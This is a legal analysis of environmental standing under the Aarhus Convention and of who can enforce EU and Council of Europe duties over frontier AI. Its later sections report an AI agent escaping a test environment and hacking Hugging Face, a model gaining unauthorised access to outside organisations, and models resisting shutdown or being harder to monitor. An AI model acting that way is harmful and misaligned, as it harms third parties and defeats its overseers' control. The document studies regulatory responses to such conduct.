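The risk of irreversible harm applies most easily to AI. The Strasbourg court normally examines violations only after they have occurred, which is of little use if the harm is an engineered pandemic or the permanent loss of control over an AI system. But severity alone has not been enough in the past. In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened applications, rejected a complaint by 19 people about France's decision to resume nuclear testing in the Pacific. They had submitted scientific reports but had not shown that damage was sufficiently probable.

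The idea of a common concern applies in part to AI. A catastrophe caused by AI could affect anyone, and no group could claim the risk as its own. But the phrase in *KlimaSeniorinnen* comes from the United Nations climate convention, whose 198 parties have all undertaken to protect the climate for present and future generations. The judges used this commitment to justify going further than they had in other environmental cases. An association suing over AI would be in a much stronger position if states had made a comparable commitment about AI.

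The argument from future generations is weaker for AI than for climate change. Greenhouse gases accumulate, so today's voters enjoy the benefits of emitting them while later generations suffer much of the harm. Many of the feared AI catastrophes would harm people who can vote now. A disaster that humanity did not recover from would also harm later generations, but their interests would largely coincide with those of today's voters. The judges' more general worry, that governments neglect serious risks for the sake of short-term interests, does apply to AI.

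AI risk currently lacks the **scientific consensus** that the court had on climate change. The judges relied on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a body that reviews the science for governments, and neither Switzerland nor any intervening state disputed its findings. The judges could therefore accept as fact that climate change is a serious threat and that governments know how to reduce it. Specialists disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is and which measures would prevent one. The relaxed version of Article 6 also requires future harm to be "real and highly probable", and an association could hardly prove that about a risk that many experts put at a few per cent.

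Another difference counts against extending the rule to frontier AI. The judges gave climate change special treatment partly because emissions come from many ordinary activities, such as farming, heating and transport, and no regulator can deal with them at a single source. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and a state can regulate them directly. In this respect AI resembles a nuclear plant or a chemical works, to which the court applies its older case law on dangerous activities. That case law may help a claimant show that a state has a duty to protect life from the risk, but it does not help an association obtain standing.

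AI claimants could then fail under both approaches. The court might deny an association standing because the case is not about climate change, as in *Cannavacciuolo*, but no government could publish a list of municipalities endangered by a future AI system, so individual applicants would have no obvious way to show that the risk affects them more than anyone else. The Swiss nuclear cases suggest that a known source and a grave possible accident would not make up for the lack of such proof.

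The Article 6 part of the judgment may be more useful to them, because it does not depend entirely on climate change. In *Gorraiz Lizarraga v Spain* (2004), the Strasbourg court had already let an association rely on Article 6 to defend its members' property and way of life. Suppose a national statute requires a regulator to inspect AI developers and gives people an enforceable right to the resulting protection, but the regulator does nothing. If the national courts refuse to consider an association's complaint, the association could argue in Strasbourg that those courts have denied it access to a court. It would still have to link the inspections to its members' own rights and show that the lawsuit could make a real difference to them.

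## What wide standing has done in practice

Supporters of wide standing expect it to make governments obey environmental law, while opponents expect crowded courts, stalled projects and judges who make policy. The Aarhus Convention has been in force for twenty-five years, long enough to test some of these predictions. An organisation that gets into court can still lose, and a government can ignore a judgment against it. Most published figures cover access to courts or success there, and far fewer cover whether the state changes what it does.

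### How open national courts are

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights cited a 2019 study that found broad standing in 13 of the 28 countries then in the EU. The study was part of the European Commission's response to the Compliance Committee's findings against the EU. According to the Commission's accompanying *Report on European Union implementation of the Aarhus Convention* (2019), the researchers started work in August 2018 and examined how people could challenge EU acts, both in the EU's own courts and through national ones. The Commission held a public consultation at the same time.

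Only 13 member states, fewer than half, offered organisations broad access to their courts. This was awkward for the European Commission, which had pointed to national courts as the alternative to the strict *Plaumann* test. The Commission later acknowledged that another of its reviews in 2019 had found "systemic shortcomings" in access to national courts. The count covers only the rules on who may sue, not how often organisations sued or what they achieved. It also predates the 2022 *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* judgment, which should have opened some courts further.

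Martins (2025), who works for the European Environmental Bureau, reviewed nearly a hundred French and German rulings on access to environmental justice from 2019 to 2024 and added case studies from other countries. French law presumes that accredited environmental associations have standing. German law lets recognised associations challenge only the kinds of decision listed in statute, and judges cannot go beyond that list even when they interpret it generously. In 2019, for example, Germany's Federal Administrative Court refused to review a noise action plan for Frankfurt airport because it considered the plan an internal document with no legal effect on outsiders.

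Martins found that the biggest obstacles were lack of standing, decisions that nobody may challenge, costs, and rules against raising objections late. The EEB campaigns for wider access, and Martins does not give the share of rulings that organisations won, so the report is more useful for identifying obstacles than for measuring how much they matter.

### How often organisations sue and win

Germany has unusually good records because its federal environment agency has repeatedly paid researchers to count lawsuits by environmental associations. *Wissenschaftliche Unterstützung des Rechtsschutzes in Umweltangelegenheiten in der 20. Legislaturperiode* (Zschiesche, Schneider and Schmidt, 2025) found court decisions in 208 such cases between 2021 and 2023, or about 69 a year. The average was 35 a year from 2013 to 2016 and rose to 63 from 2017 to 2020, after a reform allowed associations to challenge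 more kinds of decision.

The number of cases has therefore roughly doubled, but from a very low level. They make up less than 0.1% of the cases that the administrative courts decide, according to Schmidt's (2026) statement to a committee of the German parliament, *Stellungnahme zum Regierungsentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Umwelt-Rechtsbehelfsgesetzes*. Only 34 of the 399 recognised associations sued between 2021 and 2023, and three of those brought 114 lawsuits between them. One of the three, the Bavarian group Wildes Bayern, brought 31 cases under hunting law, many of them against decisions to shorten the closed season for roe deer. Without those cases, the yearly average would have fallen to 59.

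The associations wholly or partly won just over 51% of the completed cases. *Symposium zur umweltrechtlichen Verbandsklage* (2024), a conference report by UfU, the Berlin institute that worked on the study, lists 111 completed cases. The success rate therefore leaves out nearly half of the 208 cases, many of them still under appeal or decided only provisionally. An earlier study for the environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, found a similar success rate of 48.6%.

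Schmidt compares the 51% with a success rate of 6.2% for all lawsuits that German administrative courts decided in 2023. This comparison exaggerates the associations' relative success, because the general figure covers every kind of dispute with the authorities, including many asylum claims, and people can sue in the lower administrative courts without a lawyer. Associations have specialist lawyers and sue only when they think they have a good chance. It would be fairer to compare them with neighbours or companies that contest the same kinds of permit.

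The high success rate is good evidence against the fear that wide standing produces mostly hopeless lawsuits. It does not mean that half of all German permits are unlawful, because associations challenge very few of them and choose their cases carefully.

### What changes after a judgment

Success rates are a poor measure of what lawsuits change outside the courtroom. German law lets an authority correct planning errors while a lawsuit is under way, and the court may then dismiss a claim that was justified when an association filed it. The association loses, even though its lawsuit may have improved the plan.

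The hunting cases are the clearest German example of lawsuits that seem to have changed official behaviour. The group Wildes Bayern won most of them, and Schmidt found almost no further decisions on hunting law in 2024 and 2025. Schmidt infers from this that the authorities changed their practice, which seems likely, though the group may also have turned to other work.

In France, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, ordered the government to adopt plans for cities where air pollution exceeded the legal limits. The judgment alone was not enough, and the government eventually had to pay penalties totalling €40 million. In a climate case brought by the town of Grande-Synthe, the same court ordered the government in 2021 to take additional measures and had to do so again in 2023, but it declined to impose a penalty.

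Spanish organisations had less success in 2023. Greenpeace and others persuaded the Supreme Court to consider their challenge to Spain's energy and climate plan. The judges accepted that the government had not held a public dialogue that EU law required, but they refused to annul the plan, partly because such a dialogue would be complicated to organise.

Savaresi's *Courts and Climate Litigation* (October 2026) maps climate lawsuits in the EU's national courts and the Court of Justice, and studies Ireland in depth. In most of these lawsuits, plaintiffs ask judges to decide whether a government is complying with laws and commitments it has already adopted, not to make climate policy. The courts generally leave policy choices to elected institutions. This is the best available evidence on the fear that judges will take over policymaking, and it suggests that *Urgenda*, where the court set a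 national target, is unusual.

Savaresi also concludes that climate litigation helps mainly by making officials prepare their plans more carefully when they expect a court to examine them, rather than through individual judgments. This effect is hard to prove, since nobody can observe what those officials would have done without the threat of a lawsuit. Zschiesche and colleagues found some support for it when they interviewed 30 experts in 2023. Most of the experts thought that the German authorities were not enforcing environmental law properly and that lawsuits by associations helped. Both officials and campaigners said that such lawsuits could lead to better decisions, while business representatives were often more critical. These are the opinions of people involved in the disputes, but the officials' view is more persuasive because many of them had presumably lost such cases.

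### What a lawsuit costs

In January 2024 the Court of Justice confirmed that Article 9(4), which prohibits prohibitive expense, requires the cost of a lawsuit to be both within the claimant's means and objectively reasonable, so even a well-funded organisation can object to an excessive bill. Martins reports that the Compliance Committee considered even Italian filing fees of €650 for a first hearing and €950 for an appeal prohibitive. The Committee also warned that a standard Belgian charge of €1,320, which the loser pays towards the winner's costs, could deter some claimants.

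The United Kingdom's limits are much higher. In England and Wales, the court rules normally cap what a losing claimant must pay towards the other side's costs at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation. If the claimant wins, the defendant pays at most £35,000 of the claimant's costs. Since 2017 judges have been able to raise or lower these caps. Claimants also pay court fees and their own lawyers, and a winner must cover any part of their legal bill above £35,000. The caps apply to challenges against public bodies but not to private nuisance claims, which is why the Committee's long dispute with Britain over nuisance continues.

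Environmental Standards Scotland (2024) counted 45 complaints about the United Kingdom among the 200 that members of the public had sent to the Committee. Spain and Ireland came next with 12 each. Jonas Ebbesson, a former chair of the Committee, has warned against treating such numbers as a measure of compliance, because Britain also has many active campaign groups used to challenging the authorities.

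Caps on legal costs still make a considerable difference. Friends of the Earth Norway and its youth organisation challenged a permit to dump 170 million tonnes of mining waste in a fjord. They appealed after the Oslo District Court ruled against them and ordered them to pay 1.4 million kroner (about €125,000) towards the state's costs. Germany has no special limit for environmental cases either, and few organisations meet its conditions for legal aid. Schmidt thinks cost is an important reason why German associations increasingly contest small decisions, such as exemptions from species protection, instead of motorways.

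### How much delay lawsuits cause

Researchers have measured how long courts take, which is different from how long a lawsuit delays a project. In October 2015 the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not make judges disregard objections just because the claimant had not raised them during the permit procedure. The ruling created a risk that associations would hold back their best arguments and surprise the authority in court, making lawsuits longer.

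Zschiesche and colleagues tested this with lawsuits against roads and railways. Cases in courts of first instance took an average of 24.8 months before the ruling and 23.7 months between the 2017 reform and the end of 2023. So either the old restriction had not been keeping lawsuits short, or something else had replaced it. Schmidt suggests that a strict new ten-week deadline for claimants to set out their full case probably helped. The associations also still took part in the earlier permit procedure in 43 of the 51 cases where the researchers could determine this.

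Two years is still a long wait for a developer that cannot start building, but few large projects face such a lawsuit. Schmidt found about four new cases a year against transport infrastructure in 2024 and 2025, while a government website listed 315 transport projects that had reached an early stage of approval within twelve months. By this estimate, associations sued over at most 1.3% of them. Schmidt concludes that most delay comes from planning and permit procedures rather than from courts. Germany has passed laws since 2018 to speed up projects, but more than two-thirds of the experts interviewed by Zschiesche and colleagues doubted that these laws were working. The experts most often suggested giving the authorities and courts more money and staff.

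These figures probably understate the effect of litigation. They leave out projects that developers abandoned or redesigned for fear of a lawsuit, and one unresolved legal question can hold up many projects, as it did with 92 wind farms in Galicia. The law firm CMS (2026) told the German parliament that the courts did need faster procedures. Lawsuits seem to be a minor cause of late infrastructure in Germany as a whole, but can be a serious one for the few projects they affect.

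Slow courts also hurt the organisations that sue. According to Martins, an ordinary German case takes 16 months on average and an appeal adds at least another year, although requests for interim orders take only about 1.8 months. In February 2025 a court in Toulouse annulled a permit to destroy protected species along the route of a new motorway, but the builders had nearly finished the road by then.

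### Governments that want to narrow access

Germany recently widened and narrowed access in the same law. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Umwelt-Rechtsbehelfsgesetzes und weiterer umweltrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), which the Bundestag, the lower house, passed on 25 June, extends the list of decisions that associations can challenge. According to a Bundestag committee report, foundations, which have no voting members, will also be able to qualify. Schmidt considers most of these changes necessary to comply with EU law and the Convention.

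The restrictions come from the governing coalition's promise to build infrastructure faster. UfU (2026) reports that the law again allows courts to disregard an objection if the claimant deliberately held it back earlier, or could have taken part in the permit procedure but did not. Under the law, fewer lawsuits automatically suspend a permit. The government wanted associations' right to sue to expire unless they renewed their recognition, but the final version instead lets a court ask the authorities to check whether an association still qualifies.

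Critics doubt that the restrictions solve a real problem. German law already had a rule against abusive late objections, and Schmidt reports that the researchers found no case between 2017 and 2023 in which a court ruled that an association had broken it. A motion in the Bundestag accused the government of blaming environmental associations for its own failures in transport policy. The new rule on late objections may also conflict with the Court of Justice's 2015 ruling, although UfU notes that the government expects EU law to change.

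Some other restrictions are meant to help the environment. Since 2018 France has limited legal challenges to renewable energy projects to get them built faster, for example by removing one level of appeal. In 2023 the EU moved environmental assessments in designated renewable energy areas from individual projects to the overall plan for the area. A legal opinion for Zschiesche and colleagues concludes that Article 9(2) will then no longer cover those projects, so organisations will have to rely on the weaker guarantee in Article 9(3). It also concludes that this is compatible with the Convention.

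Political leaders have also objected to climate lawsuits for reasons unrelated to delay. *Bear necessities* (Wall, 2025) quotes the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, warning that challenging everything on climate grounds would "divide society fairly fast" and turn people against good climate policies. In its August 2024 response to *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the Swiss government criticised the court's interpretation of the European Convention and, as International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* records, rejected wider standing for associations in climate cases.

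Martins argues that the main threat to the Convention now comes from governments and legislatures that respond to lawsuits by restricting them, rather than from judges. The German law supports this view. Two successive studies for the government's environment agency had found that lawsuits did not take longer after courts stopped excluding late objections, yet the government chose to exclude some late objections again.

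## How far the Convention already covers dangerous technology

Courts are used to cases about roads, hunting seasons and air quality, but governments have found it harder to decide what say the public should have over technologies whose worst effects are uncertain or very unlikely. Two of these, genetically modified organisms and nuclear power, have a long history under the Aarhus Convention. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI models, are a newer source of disputes.

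### Genetically modified organisms

The governments that drafted the Convention could not agree on firm rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and Article 6(11) was their compromise. It requires each party to apply the rules on public participation to permits for deliberately releasing GMOs, such as in field trials of a modified crop, but only within the framework of national law and "to the extent feasible and appropriate". A government could therefore skip a consultation it considered inappropriate, and a complainant would struggle to show a breach.

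The parties replaced this clause at their second meeting, in Almaty, Kazakhstan, in May 2005. Under the Almaty amendment, the authority must publish a summary of the application and allow a reasonable time for public comments before it permits anyone to release a GMO or put one on the market. It must then publish its decision with reasons. It may never keep the environmental risk assessment or the emergency plans confidential. The amendment allows exceptions, for example for a product the country has already approved. Authorities also need only "endeavour" to take due account of the comments.

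The amendment does less for people who want to go to court. Article 9(2), which guarantees standing to environmental organisations, covers decisions subject to Article 6, and decisions under other articles only where national law provides for it. The amendment moved GMO permits out of Article 6 into a new Article 6 bis. Unless national law extends Article 9(2) to these permits, an organisation challenging one will probably have to rely on the weaker Article 9(3).

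The amendment needed ratification by three-quarters of the parties to take effect. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* lists 26 ratifications by April 2010, but the next seven took almost fifteen years. Ukraine supplied the last one needed on 20 January 2025, and the amendment entered into force on 20 April 2025. The UN evidently calculated the three-quarters from the smaller membership of 2005, since 33 is less than three-quarters of the present 48 parties. Kazakhstan, which hosted the meeting, has still not ratified the amendment, so the weak original clause still applies there. The twenty-year wait is a discouraging precedent for amending the Convention to cover AI.

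### Nuclear power and very unlikely accidents

The Convention's list of activities included nuclear power stations from the start. The Borssele reactor in the Netherlands had been running since 1973 on a licence with no end date, but the safety report in that licence assumed a design life of 40 years. After failing twice to close the plant early, the government signed an agreement with the operator in 2006 to let it run until the end of 2033. The government promised not to legislate for an earlier closure, and to pay compensation if it did, unless the plant no longer met safety requirements. In 2010 parliament wrote the date into law. The ministry consulted the public only in late 2012, when the operator applied to extend the design life to 60 years.

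Greenpeace Netherlands lost a challenge to the extension in the country's highest administrative court and complained to the Compliance Committee. It argued that components would age and that the plant would be exposed to the risk of terrorist attacks and extreme natural events for 50% longer. The government replied that nothing physical would change at the plant, so the extension could have no new environmental effects.

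They disagreed partly about whether to count the risk per year or over the plant's whole life. Suppose a reactor has a constant one-in-100,000 chance of a severe accident each year. Extending its life from 40 to 60 years does not change that yearly figure, but it raises the chance of an accident at some point in the plant's life from about 0.04% to about 0.06%, and ageing parts could raise it further. Both lifetime figures are tiny, but an accident could do enormous damage.

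The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Findings and recommendations with regard to communication ACCC/C/2014/104* (2018) contain no such estimate. The Committee considered it "inconceivable" that a reactor could run for 20 more years without the potential for significant environmental effects. That potential was enough to require public participation, so Greenpeace did not have to prove an accident was likely. The Committee also treated the permitted duration of an activity as one of its operating conditions, eight years before the Court of Justice reasoned similarly about the wind farm in Leuze-en-Hainaut.

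The Dutch consultation came too late to satisfy the Convention, which requires participation while all options are open. The minister had repeatedly told people who commented that the end date was already fixed. The ministry could still have refused the extension, but only on safety grounds, and the Committee reasoned that this did not leave all options open. It found a breach and recommended that the Netherlands apply the participation rules whenever an authority reconsiders the duration of a nuclear activity. The finding did not close the reactor or bring its end date forward.

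In a later case, the Committee explicitly referred to accidents. Spain had extended the life of two reactors at Almaraz, about 100 kilometres from Portugal, by seven to eight years without consulting anyone in either country. *ACCC/C/2020/183 (Spain)*, a commentary by the British barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, explains that the Committee relied on both continued waste production and the possibility of an accident. Spain objected that EU law required no environmental assessment for an extension without physical works. The Committee replied that the Convention imposes its own obligation, and it had no doubt that the public concerned included people in Portugal.

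The Committee also considers the worries of people living within range when it decides who is affected. These rules concern who may take part. In a French case that Schneider and Andrusevych include, the Committee noted that the Convention does not address the criteria for approving an activity, such as its effects on health or its usefulness. An authority may therefore consult everyone within range of a reactor and still accept a risk that most of them would refuse.

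### Data centres and secret figures

The Convention lets people who live near a planned data centre ask any public authority that holds the figures how much electricity and water the centre will use, but it gives them no general right to question the company. They may learn more during the permit procedure. Data centres are not on the Convention's list of activities, but its participation rules apply if national law requires an environmental impact assessment with public involvement.

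In Luxembourg, the campaign group Environmental Movement used such a procedure to file a 30-page objection to Google's planned data centre in Bissen. According to Chronicle.lu, the assessment gave the site a power usage effectiveness of 1.3, compared with an average of 1.09 across Google's network. Power usage effectiveness is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses, so 1.3 means an extra 30% for cooling and other overheads. The group relied on the assessment for a figure specific to this site that it could criticise.

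Figures for data centres that are already running are harder to get. Under an EU regulation of March 2024, operators of data centres with a computing power demand of at least 500 kilowatts must report their energy and water use to a European database. The public can see only national and EU totals, because Article 5(5) requires the European Commission and the member states to keep the figures for each site confidential.

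Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, found that Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had proposed this clause and that the Commission adopted it almost word for word. The Commission responded that confidentiality had always been part of its plan. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities that they had to keep the figures secret. The Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll* quotes a Commission official saying that requests from the media and the public had "been so far refused".

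Microsoft had argued that competitors could use the figures to see where demand was growing, and that attackers could use bandwidth data to calculate how much traffic would disable a site. The security concern is serious, but it hardly justifies hiding how much water a site uses. The Commission did not rely on it. Landmark Chambers' *The EU Data Centre Regulation* points out that Article 5(5) refers only to the operators' commercial interests.

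The Convention allows an authority to protect commercial information, but the authority must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. In 2010 the Court of Justice held that authorities must weigh these interests in each case. The Committee found Slovakia in breach for a directive that made whole categories of nuclear information secret, with no possibility of release. Article 5(5) looks very similar to that directive, and ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that it could violate EU transparency rules. Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* reports that members of the European Parliament have asked the Commission to drop the provision.

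The Commission had refused an earlier request from Papaevangelou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam. In February 2026 Papaevangelou asked for the figures with the names of sites and operators removed, arguing that they were information on emissions, for which EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosure. This is open to doubt, because a site emits nothing by drawing electricity from the grid, although its diesel generators do produce emissions. The lack of any case-by-case weighing is probably the better argument.

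Even a successful request might produce little useful information. Only 36% of the data centres that should report have done so, and the Commission considers about a fifth of the reported data unreliable. According to sources close to the matter, it fears that more operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. In December 2025 the Commission proposed limiting public consultation in environmental assessments to 90 days, which would affect many of the largest data centre projects.

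### The definition of environmental information and four AI harms

Lawyers writing about AI and the Convention have mostly treated AI as a tool. *Dawn of a new information frontier* (Whittaker and Weaver, 2025) examines how AI could help the public and the state to use the right of access to environmental information, whether it might take over their roles, and whether its use complies with the Convention's procedures. For example, an authority that answered every request with a chatbot's summary would probably breach Article 4, which entitles people to copies of the documents. Whether the Convention covers dangers caused by AI is a separate question that depends on what counts as the environment.

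Article 2(3) defines environmental information as information in any material form on three subjects:

- the state of elements of the environment, such as air, water, soil and biological diversity, including GMOs;
- factors such as substances, energy and radiation, and activities or measures, that affect or are likely to affect those elements;
- people's health, safety and living conditions, along with buildings and cultural sites, but only "inasmuch as they are or may be affected" by those elements, or by such factors or activities acting through them.

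Human safety therefore counts only if the danger reaches people through the environment. A toxic gas release falls within the definition in Article 2(3) because the gas travels through the air, but a shooting that kills as many people does not. Strictly speaking, the definition applies to requests for information. Article 9(3) covers breaches of national law "relating to the environment". The treaty doesn't define that phrase, but Article 2(3) is a good guide to its meaning.

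Pollution from a power plant is the easiest AI harm to fit into this definition. If a developer runs a data centre on gas turbines, the exhaust affects the air and, through it, the neighbours' lungs. The neighbours can request emissions data from the regulator and, if the turbines are large enough, take part in the permit decision. If the operator exceeds a legal limit, they can challenge the breach under Article 9(3), subject to national rules on standing. But they would have the same rights if the turbines powered an aluminium smelter, and none of these rights concerns what the AI model can do.

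An engineered pathogen is partly covered. A genetically modified virus is a GMO, so the definition probably includes a laboratory's permit to handle it and the assessment of what an escape would do. An illness that spreads through air or water also resembles the toxic cloud, though one spread only by touch does not. The AI model that helped someone design the virus is much harder to bring under the Convention. A campaigner who wanted the model's test results would have to argue that releasing the model is an activity "likely to affect" the environment, even though the harm depends on a criminal misusing it. Greenpeace made a similar argument about terrorist attacks on the Borssele reactor, but the Committee did not rule on it separately, and a reactor, unlike a model, contains the dangerous material itself. The Almaty amendment would not help either, because it covers permit decisions and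 someone planning an attack would not apply for a permit.

Illness caused by a cyberattack on a water system falls within the definition if the attackers change the state of the water, for example by releasing untreated sewage into a river or adding too much of a treatment chemical to the supply. If they only switch off the pumps, people may suffer just as badly, but the harm comes from a failed service rather than a change in the water. A rule that makes water companies secure their controls to prevent pollution could plausibly be environmental law, since the Court of Justice looked at a rule's purpose when it dealt with software in type-approved cars. A general cybersecurity statute probably could not. Authorities may also withhold details of a system's weaknesses if disclosure would harm public security.

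The Convention does not plausibly cover loss of control over an AI system, meaning that its developers can no longer correct it or shut it down. The Committee readily treated the safety report for a Slovak nuclear plant as environmental information, because an accident there would spread radiation through air, soil and water. A report that a model resists being shut down does not describe a comparable path to environmental harm. Such a system might eventually cause some, but so might a war or a financial crisis, and if that were enough, the definition of environmental information would cover almost everything. The Committee's willingness to consider very unlikely disasters does not change this, because it applies only to activities that the Convention already covers.

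The best remaining argument relies on Article 1, which refers to an environment adequate to people's health and well-being. In a case against Belarus, the Committee read the Convention's ban on harassing campaigners broadly, applying it whenever people seek information, participation or justice to protect their right to such an environment. Landmark Chambers suggests this may make Article 1 a source of additional rights, but notes that governments dispute it. However, the Committee was protecting environmental campaigners, and its reasoning does not treat every threat to well-being as an environmental one.

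## Which duties states have over frontier AI, and who can enforce them

Because the Aarhus Convention covers only dangers that reach people through the environment, a group worried that humans could lose control of an AI system has to look for the state's duty in other law. Several legal instruments oblige governments to act on AI, but few let anyone outside government enforce those obligations. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), a study of 49 AI governance documents from 19 American states, distinguishes an agency's duty, which officials owe to their superiors, from a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina's framework, for example, directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but expressly creates no enforceable right.

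### The EU AI Act and the summer's escaped agents

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, may enforce these rules against developers.

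The Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and the Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In September, a spokesman for the Commission reminded developers that it could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

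The Office already had two incidents to investigate. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given it documents. The Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

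By late November the Commission had asked the two companies for more information. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model is put on the market, and the OpenAI agent escaped during a test. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary republished by Huxiu, calls this a structural gap, because the duties to document, test and report all depend on a model being on the market. The Commission can reply that the Act's preamble says developers should reduce systemic risk throughout a model's life. That reply is stronger if the company was testing a new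 version of something it already sold.

Whether the Act covers internal tests determines which kind of failure to regulate an organisation could complain about. If it does cover them and the Office ignores a dangerous test, the Office is failing to apply an existing rule. If internal tests are exempt, the Office has no EU rule to enforce, and only the legislature can create one.

### Complaints, expert alerts and consumer lawsuits

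Article 85 of the EU AI Act allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement to complain to the relevant market surveillance authority (consolidated text of July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*). The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that complainants need no particular interest or standing, so an organisation can complain even if the system has not harmed it.

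The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, but Article 85 does not set a deadline or entitle the complainant to a decision on whether someone broke the law. Under the EU's data protection law, by contrast, a complainant can go to court if a data protection authority does nothing with the complaint for three months, and can ask a non-profit organisation to bring the case on their behalf.

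Article 85 is also a poor fit for frontier models. Complaints under it go to market surveillance authorities, which are mostly national bodies that supervise AI systems, such as a hiring tool or a medical device, while the AI Office supervises the underlying models. The Act's chapter on supervising models expressly gives a right to complain only to companies that build products on those models. The AI Office has since opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, but these do not by themselves oblige it to act on the complaints it receives.

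The Act's preamble, reproduced on the European Commission's *Recital 170* page, justifies this modest arrangement by stating that EU and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whose rights an AI system adversely affects. That may be true for a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool, but it is much less convincing for a danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

Independent experts have a more formal way to raise concerns, through a scientific panel to which the Commission has recruited 60 of them, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. At least a simple majority of members must support the alert, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). Even then, the Commission "may"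 use its powers, according to Springlex's *Article 90 Alerts of systemic risks by the scientific panel* (2024). A campaign group can send the experts evidence but cannot make them vote on it, and neither the group nor the panel can make the Commission respond.

The closest equivalent to an Article 9(3) claim is a representative action under EU consumer law. A 2020 directive lets approved bodies, usually consumer organisations, ask a national court to stop a company from breaking listed EU laws if the breach harms or may harm consumers collectively. They do not have to prove that any consumer has lost money. The legislature added the AI Act to the list, so in principle a consumer organisation could sue a developer that released a model without the required safety assessment.

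It is unclear whether a judge would accept that a risk of cyberattacks or engineered disease affects people *as consumers*, and whether a private lawsuit is compatible with the Commission's exclusive power to enforce the rules on models. The defendant would also be the company, so an organisation that wants to challenge the AI Office for doing nothing would need a different kind of case.

### Suing over the AI Office's inaction

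The EU treaties allow lawsuits against an institution that fails to act. The claimant must first call on the institution to act and wait two months. If the Commission replies within that time that it will not open an investigation, it no longer legally counts as having failed to act, and the claimant has to challenge the reply instead.

Whichever route the organisation takes, the EU courts will require it to show direct and individual concern. An order to fix a model would be addressed to the developer and would benefit a safety organisation no more than anyone else. Internal review, which spares environmental organisations this test, is available only for breaches of environmental law. A company that the agents had hacked would be better placed to meet the test, because it could at least argue that the incident set it apart from the general public.

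The organisation would then have to deal with the Commission's discretion. The EU courts have long held that nobody can compel the Commission to act where the law leaves the decision to it, and under the Act the Commission "may" request information, evaluate models or demand safety measures. After the requests of 2026, the Commission could also say that it was already acting. The organisation would be asking judges to rule that requesting information was too weak a response and that the Commission should have ordered a recall.

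The EU could have given civil society organisations rights under the AI Act similar to those of complainants in competition law. If the Commission rejects a cartel complaint from a business with a legitimate interest, it must issue a reasoned decision, which the business can challenge in court. The Commission still chooses its priorities, but it must explain them if the business brings a challenge.

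For now, civil society groups rely on persuasion. Uuk's newsletter for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation, describes an open letter from three such groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check what developers report about themselves. Such a letter would not count as access to justice under Article 9(3) of the Aarhus Convention.

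Organisations do have one enforceable right against the Office, which is to request its files under the EU's general law on access to documents. Because a refusal is addressed to them, they can challenge it without proving individual concern. But the Commission can invoke exceptions for trade secrets and ongoing investigations, which probably cover much of the most interesting material.

### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

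The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a separate treaty, opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, but a signature alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The full obligations apply to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, including the frontier developers, a state may apply the same obligations or take "other appropriate measures". A government that issued guidance instead of legislation could therefore argue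 that it had complied.

The treaty excludes national defence and lets states leave out activities that protect national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. That exception, which the AI Act lacks, would probably cover an agent that breaks out of a test and enters a database of medical records.

Parties must provide accessible and effective remedies, but only to the extent that their other international obligations require such remedies. People concerned must be able to complain to a competent authority. On public participation, parties must "seek to ensure" that society debates the important questions about AI, "as appropriate". This wording resembles the weak clause on genetically modified organisms that the Aarhus parties spent twenty years replacing.

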